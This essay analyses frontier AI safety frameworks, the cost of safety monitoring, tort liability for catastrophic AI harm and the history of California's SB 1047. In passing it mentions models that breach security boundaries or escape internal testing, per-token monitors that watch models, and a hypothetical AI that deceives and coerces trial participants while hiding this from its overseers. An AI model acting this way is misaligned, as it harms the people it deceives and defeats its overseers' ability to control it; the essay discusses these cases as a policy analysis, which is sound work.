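In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach its High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For models that reach the higher, Critical threshold, it requires safeguards "during development, irrespective of deployment plans".

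The trigger for this commitment is fairly specific. A model reaches High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The required response is much vaguer, because OpenAI decides what counts as "sufficiently".

OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, the company paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Eleven days later, some training and evaluation had met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks were still on hold.

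Anthropic has moved away from commitments of this kind. Under its earlier policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

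The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that under the new policy Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

Researchers at GovAI, a policy research centre, think it is better on balance for Anthropic to be honest about such limits than to keep promises it wouldn't follow. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The effect on Anthropic's legal duties is less clear, because the company handles California's SB 53 through a separate compliance framework.

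### How firm are the promises?

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how much twelve companies commit to in their frameworks. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (met to the highest standard), another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers combined the scores into four areas of equal weight. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

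| Area | Median | Highest-scoring company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Promises to halt development were weak. No company scored above 50% for a policy of stopping when it cannot achieve adequate safeguards, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, but only where its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might lapse once a rival's model could do the same. Under its policy, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances.

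METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies it compared, and for halting development in eight. This looks more encouraging than Stelling and colleagues' findings because METR counted whether a policy included such a condition, while they judged how tightly the condition bound the company. Both can be right, because many companies say they would stop without saying clearly when.

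These promises are also hard to apply because none of the companies stated how likely a given amount of harm would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That gives a rough figure for the loss in the Hand formula, but OpenAI did not say what probability of such a loss it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

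Companies scored close to zero on finding previously unlisted kinds of risk, and their plans for keeping control of a misbehaving model were mostly research directions. They did better on who decides whether a model goes ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

These scores measure documents, and a company can be more or less careful than its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, despite having promised to share such results. They could judge whether a company had set thresholds, but not whether those thresholds were sensible. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored is the May 2025 version, which Anthropic has since replaced.

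Even so, the peer ceiling of 54% is good evidence that companies could promise more, because each part of it comes from something a competitor has already published. SB 53 may discourage them from promising more, because it penalises companies for breaking their promises and vague promises are hard to break.

### What the work costs

The most useful public figure on the resources required is for computing power. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing that the monitored models use to produce output, known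 as inference computing.

At that rate, a training run that needed $100 million of monitored inference would cost about $20 million more. The rate varies a lot between tasks and applies only to monitored computing, so it doesn't show that safety takes a fifth of OpenAI's whole computing budget.

The delays have been easier to see. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, with no restart date. The 11-day stop came in September, followed by the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar amount.

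These delays are a poor guide to how much a duty of care would delay an ordinary release. OpenAI was rebuilding its research systems after a serious failure, and much of that work should not need repeating for every model. A company that had built strong isolation and monitoring from the start might have avoided some of the delay. But OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new requirements, including safety cases, continue to slow releases.

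Other steps take a long time but don't necessarily delay a launch. Anthropic's comparison of automated and human red-teaming covered almost five months of bounty programmes, which ran while its models were on sale.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A company that trains models day and night would need qualified people on call at all hours. Illinois's yearly audits will add a fee, which presumably depends on how much the auditor has to examine.

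Whether a company can afford all this depends partly on which costs grow with its business. Monitoring costs depend on use, so a developer with few customers would pay little. Analysing threats, running uplift trials and defending the weights against skilled thieves cost much the same however many customers there are. If those fixed costs came to $20 million a year, an illustrative figure, they would be 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 4% for one at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. A university group with a $5 million grant could not pay them.

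Small developers cannot afford to train a frontier model, so today's laws largely don't apply to them. The laws could come to apply to them if computing gets cheaper while the legal thresholds stay the same. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, and suggests that one safety analysis could cover a broad category of models instead of a single release. That would help a university that publishes several similar models, as long as none of them had a dangerous ability that the others lacked.

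Kierans and colleagues argue that careful documentation can save developers money by reducing their exposure to liability, and that strict documentation rules for aviation software helped innovation. Their evidence comes from other industries. It makes similar savings plausible for AI companies but doesn't show how large they would be.

For the largest developers, the biggest drawback of careful pre-release work is probably that rivals gain ground while they wait. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that slower progress "will be well worth this cost", as Business Today reports, but he also warned about competitive pressure and supported common federal requirements. A two-week pause sets a company back much more if its competitors keep training than if they have to stop too. A duty that applied to every frontier developer would therefore set each of them back less than taking the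 same precautions alone, though they could still lose ground to competitors beyond the law's reach.

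## How much care is reasonable when the possible loss is enormous?

A developer can always run another test or add another filter, so a duty of reasonable care needs a stopping point. Under the Hand formula, the developer can stop when the next precaution would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent. When the possible loss is very large, the formula can require expensive safeguards, and sometimes keeping the model off the market.

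### A trillion-dollar example

Suppose a new model could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a $60 million safeguard would halve the chance of that happening. Releasing the model would be worth $2 billion to society, including the company's profit. These figures are invented.

If the chance of disaster without the safeguard is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million. The safeguard would prevent half of that, $50 million, for $60 million, so reasonable care doesn't require it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected loss, and a developer that left it out would be negligent. Reasonable care requires the safeguard once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,300.

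Withholding the model is also a precaution. Its burden is the benefit society gives up, which is $2 billion minus the $60 million cost of the safeguard, or $1.94 billion. The safeguard leaves half the original risk, and the expected loss from that half exceeds $1.94 billion once the original risk is above about 0.39%, or 1 in 260. Above that level, even a release with the safeguard fails the test, so the only reasonable care is not to release the model.

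The line between care and no release therefore depends on a probability that nobody can yet measure. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. It would take about 770 comparable releases without a disaster to show that the risk was below 0.39%, and 25,000 to show that it was below 0.012%. Frontier developers release far fewer models than that, and each generation can do more than the last, so the earlier releases aren't comparable. Estimates have to rest on judgement, and two competent experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. In this example, the difference between 0.1% and 1% decides whether the company may release the model at all.

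A developer can also wait. Suppose a six-month delay would cost society $200 million and let the developer halve the remaining risk again. At an original risk of 1 in 1,000, the delay would prevent $250 million of expected loss, more than it would cost, so the developer must wait under the formula. Yet a safeguarded release would easily pass the same test if the only alternative were never releasing. A duty of care can therefore require a pause at a much lower risk than would justify a permanent stop.

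The example also assumes that no rival offers an equally dangerous model. If one does, holding this model back prevents less harm, and the 0.39% threshold rises.

### Would a court blame the decision to release?

All this matters in practice only if courts will treat releasing a system as negligent in itself. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a system given how little anyone knows about controlling it. Courts treat driving in a similar way. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. If Weil is right, a company that had used every known technique could escape liability however large the remaining risk.

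Ketan Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). The article cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a drug maker's duty as a continuum that runs from warning of a danger, through a stronger warning, to not selling the drug at all. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case about a cricket ball that hit someone outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

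These cases show that a claimant can make this argument, though neither fits frontier AI very closely. The Pennsylvania court described drugs too harmful for anyone to use, but a frontier model is useful to most people who have it and dangerous in the hands of a few. The cricket club won its case because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground.

Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes dismiss claims that merely making a product was negligent. They may be deferring to social norms, such as the one that allows a driver to take the scenic route although it endangers more pedestrians. But no comparable norm favours releasing a model that its developer can't make safe. Jurors also tend to receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, which don't distinguish between doing something carelessly and doing it at all. After a catastrophe, a court would probably let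 a jury consider whether releasing the model was negligent. This remains untested, since Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

Many of the worst scenarios involve a criminal who misuses the model. Frontier developers would struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen this, because their own public warnings help make misuse foreseeable, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

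Even foreseeable misuse doesn't always lead to liability. Courts have shielded gun makers from some claims over misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society, and have held that car dealers need not check whether a customer has a driving licence. A court might treat the developer of a general-purpose model the same way. It would be less likely to do so if the developer had carelessly let someone steal the model's weights, because courts often impose a duty to guard dangerous things against theft, at least when severe harm is easy to foresee.

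### Paying for carelessness or paying for harm

Under negligence, a court examines how carefully a company carried on an activity. Strict liability also makes the company pay for harm that results from carrying on the activity at all, even with reasonable care. If the developer of the model with a 1 in 1,000 risk installs the safeguard and the disaster happens anyway, a court applying the Hand formula would find no negligence, and the victims would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $1 trillion. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, describes a lenient negligence rule as an economic subsidy for the activities it covers.

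One of Ramakrishnan's two main objections to strict liability is that a company would pay for all the harm its model caused while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose the developer in the example keeps $300 million of the $2 billion. After buying the safeguard, it has $240 million left, so if it had to cover every loss, release would stop being profitable at a risk of about 0.048%. Between 0.048% and 0.39%, strict liability would be a de facto shutdown of models whose release would still benefit society.

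The other objection is that a developer could become insolvent before paying for all the harm it causes. A developer with $50 billion in assets has no financial reason to care whether it causes a $50 billion loss or a $1 trillion one. The table shows the levels of risk at which each decision changes for a company that considers only its own money.

| Whose costs and benefits decide | Safeguard worth buying above | Release not worthwhile above |
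|---|---|---|
| Society's (the Hand formula) | 0.012% | 0.39% |
| Company under strict liability, able to pay $1 trillion | 0.012% | 0.048% |
| Company under strict liability, with $50 billion in assets | 0.24% | 0.96% |

Strict liability can therefore deter too much when the company can pay for the harm, and far too little when it can't.

Negligence deals with this somewhat better, according to Ramakrishnan. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a release with a 1% risk of a $1 trillion loss and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of a $5 trillion loss. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to give up the higher profit. Under negligence, choosing the more cautious release might persuade a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing.

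Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows the limits of this incentive. A company with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion loss. It can reduce the chance of that loss to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million, or to 0.1% for $200 million. The Hand formula requires the $200 million package, because the last $150 million prevents $800 million of expected loss. But a company that buys only the $10 million package has a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion, which is an expected cost of $50 million. It would not spend another $190 million to avoid that, even if that protected it from every lawsuit. It might pay for the $50 million package, but only if the court would accept that as enough.

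Ramakrishnan concedes that liability alone cannot make a developer take adequate care against losses that would bankrupt it. Liability might even make things worse, because a company that already faces a ruinous claim has less to lose from a second disaster and may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Improving negligence law

Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence as the foundation, largely because it covers more than product liability, the body of law on defective goods. Product liability generally applies only when someone has sold or distributed a product. Negligence also covers a model that escapes during internal testing, or one whose weights are stolen.

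The article proposes two changes that judges could make themselves. Negligence law gives little protection against purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent might have no claim. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it. The second change would let a jury find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it did wrong if a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. This would help victims who can't find an expert to testify, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

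Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, makes what is probably the best argument against relying on negligence. The standard pushes companies to adopt well-established safety practices but gives them little reason to invent better ones. The tugboat case partly answers this, because Learned Hand was willing to blame a whole trade for not using radios, but radios already existed. A court can hardly blame a company for lacking a safety technique that nobody has discovered, and very capable models may need such techniques. The court could still blame the company for releasing the model without them, so the question is again whether release itself can be negligent.

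Proving causation is less of a problem than it looks. Weil argues that a victim would struggle to prove that the tests a developer skipped would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, for example, a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it raised the chance of that kind of accident.

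A more serious weakness of every kind of liability is that it may discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers, because investigations create documents that victims can later use to show that the developers knew about the dangers. It may also encourage developers to publish a model's weights, because running the model on their own servers produces usage logs that could link them to an attack. Legislators could counter this by increasing damages for companies that hadn't hired independent investigators, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough and concludes that independent parties need legal powers to check developers' work before harm occurs. This is a change from 2024, when Ramakrishnan suggested in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed safety rules might be premature.

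### Charging for near misses

Weil would deal with insolvency by making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. If a small accident shows that a system could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to compensate, the company would pay the victims punitive damages that reflect that larger risk.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants, giving each another $20 million.

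The award would be 200 times the ordinary damages. US courts have been reluctant to approve very high multiples, and they normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

The 0.2% in this example is no easier to measure than the risks in the Hand formula. Weil responds that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate like this, and that a jury that has seen how a system failed knows more than a regulator did beforehand. The jury would know more about the system's tendency to deceive people. But it is much harder to estimate how often such deception would lead to a trillion-dollar loss, and a single clinical trial would reveal little about that.

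The scheme also depends on near misses happening and reaching court. If only one deployment in ten led to a lawsuit like this, the company's expected punitive damages would be $200 million, a tenth of the risk it had created. Weil accepts that the approach works badly when warning shots are unlikely, as they might well be with a model that helps a single competent terrorist.

Weil would have governments separately subsidise the benefits of useful models that strict liability would suppress. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a general subsidy wouldn't affect how a company sets its model to answer particular questions. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused an answer about the safe dose of a medicine would make its model refuse too often, however large its grant. This objection is much weaker if strict liability applies only to catastrophes, since most everyday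 answers could not contribute to one.

### Two model bills

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would treat developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. That means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness for at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or property damage above $1 billion. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could recover the whole amount from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified copies.

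The main argument for the bill is that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the companies' labs (Future of Life Institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). Keith Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), thinks courts might reach a similar result without a new statute by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. He uses the breaches that OpenAI's models committed in July 2026 as an example of a danger that care can reduce but not remove. But he acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the ultrahazardous doctrine to physical harm, and the known losses in those breaches were of data. Ramakrishnan adds that the doctrine generally excludes activities in common use, so the argument gets weaker as more companies build dangerous models. A statute would avoid both problems.

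The strongest objection to the bill is that a company willing to risk bankruptcy could release whatever it liked, because the bill has no equivalent of Weil's punitive damages for near misses and doesn't require insurance. The state's Attorney General could ask for an injunction, but the bill doesn't specify what conduct a court could order a company to stop before a catastrophe happened.

The bill might also cover more than its title suggests. The Future of Life Institute counts deaths over any 12-month period and across all of a developer's models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 deaths a year from suicide or medical error without any single disaster. The developer would then be strictly liable for those deaths, and would have the same reason to make its model refuse to answer useful questions.

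The second draft, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would define frontier models as products. Courts are divided on whether software is a product, according to Ramakrishnan, although a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. Under the bill, a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider how well the developer had tested it, how independent the testers were, whether people could realistically intervene to stop it, and how well its safeguards resisted attack. If the developer failed to produce its safety records for the relevant period, the court could assume they were unfavourable. Careful pre-release work would therefore be a large part of the developer's defence, but not a complete one, because a model could still be defective if the developer had followed every regulation. The bill also keeps existing product liability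 doctrines, so it may not cover a model that causes harm before anyone has sold or distributed it.

Some proposals would reduce liability instead. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over large-scale harm if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). A company that was careless but not reckless in leaving out the $60 million safeguard might then owe nothing. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

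### Could insurers set the price?

Weil also suggests requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would have its own money at stake and would probably be more cautious than the developer. A developer that could neither find affordable cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model.

How severe this would be depends on how much cover the law required. Suppose the developer in the example has installed its safeguard, leaving a risk of 1 in 2,000. An insurer covering the full $1 trillion would have to charge at least $500 million to break even, which is more than the developer's profit from the model. Insurers probably couldn't promise $1 trillion even as a group. If the law required only $10 billion of cover, the break-even premium would be $5 million. Almost any frontier developer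 could afford that, but the price would reflect only 1% of the possible loss. Real premiums would be higher, because insurers charge extra for risks they can't estimate.

Insurance for smaller AI losses seems to work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but that catastrophic risks are "another story". The paper favours strict liability with a cap for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a similar arrangement for the US nuclear industry, requiring insurance but capping what operators could owe. Weil rejects that arrangement because a cap frees companies from paying for the largest disasters. But a cap close to the value of a company's assets would make little difference to its incentives, unless courts also made companies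 pay for near misses.

If no insurer will cover catastrophic AI risk and the law doesn't require insurance, development will probably continue. Insurance protects a company's assets, and a company that would go bankrupt with or without insurance gains little from a larger policy. Uninsurability might even reduce liability. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.*, California's Supreme Court refused to hold manufacturers liable for harm from other companies' products, partly because it doubted that they could insure against such unknown risks. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability can reasonably be imposed on AI companies.

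If insurance were compulsory and insurers refused to write the policies, every developer without enough capital of its own would have to stop deploying the models concerned, even if no court or regulator had found them too dangerous to release.

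## Why did critics call California's SB 1047 a ban?

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have created a duty of care for frontier models that the state could enforce before a catastrophe occurred. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Opponents had argued since the spring that no developer could comply, so the bill would in effect ban frontier models, or at least open-weight ones. Legislators rewrote the bill several times, partly in response, and some objections that were fair in the spring no longer applied by September.

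### What the final bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million.

The bill was about "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight.

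Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, much like today's safety frameworks. The protocol had to describe the tests, the conditions for a shutdown and the developer's other commitments precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had kept them.

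Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer also had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. A separate clause prohibited use or release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A year later, New York's first bill contained a similar prohibition.

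The bill would have let the Attorney General fine a developer whose violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations, so a first fine for the cheapest covered model could have reached about $10 million. Courts could also have awarded damages and issued injunctions.

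To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer that did as much as its competitors could still have lost, as the tugboat owners did.

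### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The early versions were stricter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, describes a "positive safety determination" that developers had to attempt before training. To make it, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that couldn't do this could still train the model, but only if it met many further duties and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

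In April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed this determination a "limited duty exemption". By June, the bill set the required level of confidence at "reasonable assurance", which it defined briefly, saying that the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." The definition appears in the marked-up text attached to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which also proposed abolishing the exemption.

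| | March 2024 | After the June amendments | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or accept further duties | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Training | Developer must "refrain" if an unreasonable risk remains | Needs a protocol that gives reasonable assurance | Needs a protocol that would amount to reasonable care |
| Release | Developer must "refrain" if an unreasonable risk remains | Prohibited at unreasonable risk | Prohibited at unreasonable risk |
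| Official guidance | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it | Developer must consider it |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Auditor's certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, no certificate needed |
| Certifying compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| Main fines | For any violation | For any violation | For harm or an imminent threat |

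The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered most at the start of training. The June text required a developer to have a protocol that provided reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that had tried every known precaution and still wasn't confident could not honestly write that protocol, so it could not lawfully start training. The August text only required the protocol to set out precautions that would amount to reasonable care. The same company could then have trained its model, but it still could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk.

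The amendment also changed which side a lack of evidence would hurt. Under the earlier text, the developer needed reasonable assurance, so every gap in the evidence would have counted against the developer. Under the final text, the Attorney General would presumably have had to prove that the developer was careless or the risk unreasonable, which is difficult when nobody can measure the risk.

The bill's sponsors presented the new "reasonable care" wording as a clarification. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers can't foresee every harm. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, because courts have applied that standard for centuries.

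### Could anyone show that a model was harmless?

The policy analyst Dean Ball attacked the bill the week it was introduced, in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He asked how a developer could ever reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would help with a cyberattack. In his example, a hacker with poor English claims to be the IT director of a wastewater plant and asks a model for an email telling employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polite email, and the hacker adds a malicious link. GPT-4, then one of the most carefully tested models, wrote such an email for Ball. Whether the email led to a disaster would depend on how well the plant had protected itself, which the developer couldn't know.

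Ball's example shows why a developer can't foresee every misuse, but the bill didn't require that. It counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. A hacker who can get the same email from a fluent friend or a smaller model gains little from a covered one.

Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024) shows that by April, Ball was describing the bill as requiring developers to "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. The Caltech researchers who called such proof "virtually impossible" and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* made the same objection. They were right that no developer could give a guarantee, but Brookings notes that when the Caltech letter came out, the bill required only reasonable assurance.

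The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made a better argument, based on timing. A developer had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could hardly know what the model could do until after training and testing. CalChamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that prevented companies from training frontier models at all. Chamber of Progress likewise objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers had to certify safety before testing began.

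The timing problem was real, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted it as a reason to abolish the exemption. But it never amounted to a ban on training, since a developer that couldn't claim the exemption could still train a model under the additional duties. A separate instruction in the March text, not to begin training while an unreasonable risk remained, came closer to a ban. Legislators deleted both the exemption and that instruction in June.

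One version of the argument still applied after every amendment because it didn't depend on the word "guarantee". House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the speaker of the state assembly that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to apply the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". The sponsors replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill asked only for reasonable care in testing and reducing risks, which many leading developers had already agreed to. Scientists including Yoshua Bengio also cited these voluntary commitments in a letter of support, TIME reported.

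The sponsors' reply is convincing about the duty to test, because a company can make a reasonable effort even with imperfect tests. It is weaker on the prohibition, because a company that had promised to run tests had not necessarily agreed that a court could stop the release if the results were unclear.

### Answering for what other people build

Many critics thought the law should punish people who misuse a model, not the company that made it. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but said they could not fix the bill's basic fault, which was that it regulated model development instead of misuse. The letter quoted eight of California's members of Congress, who thought it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products". Ball compared the bill to an imagined 1980s law making computer manufacturers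 responsible for any major harm someone committed with a computer.

NetChoice described the bill accurately, but it objected to regulating developers at all, so no amendment could have satisfied it. Ball's comparison is less fair because it describes strict liability for every major harm. The bill covered only catastrophes, and it didn't make developers liable for every catastrophe that involved their models.

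The bill also made the original developer take precautions against harm from "derivatives" of its model, including copies that other people had fine-tuned. Brookings considers this a real flaw in the May version, because someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it. In June the Assembly committee amended the bill so that anyone who used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model became the responsible developer.

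That is nearly a third of the computing needed for a model to be covered by the bill, and the committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee also cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

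The comparison suggests that safeguards are easy to undo. It doesn't show that a few hundred thousand tokens could make a safe model catastrophic, because a change in behaviour isn't the same as a new ability to build weapons. The committee's solution was to let a new state body revise the threshold starting in 2027.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This was wrong, because the duties fell on developers, and people who fine-tuned a model with less than 3 × 10^25 operations didn't count as its developers. The firm also said that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. Brookings lists this as a misrepresentation, but it was literally true of the June text, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. But if 10^26 operations cost $100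 million, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would cost about $30 million, which few small companies could afford. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum.

Those amendments also limited critical harm to harm that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled". According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a judge would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm without the developer's help. The new definition of derivatives was oddly drafted and, read literally, excluded copies that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But a court might still have held the original developer responsible if its own model had materially enabled the harm.

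By August, then, the bill required a developer to take reasonable care over what others might do with its model, but did not hold the developer responsible for everything they did. A company that offered its model only on its own servers could probably have met that duty by limiting who could fine-tune the model and monitoring what they did.

### Open-weight models

A company that publishes its model's weights can't see how people use their copies, and it can't repair a safeguard or recall the model once people have downloaded it. Brookings reported in 2024 that determined people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

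The best-known complaint about open models concerned the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, claimed that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The Assembly committee had tried to rule this out in June, assuring the open-source community in its analysis that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. But the amended definition of a shutdown covered "a covered model" as well as "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The words about control applied only to derivatives, so the requirement could be read, as Li read it, to include copies of the original model that the developer didn't control. The August text fixed this by limiting the requirement to models the developer controlled.

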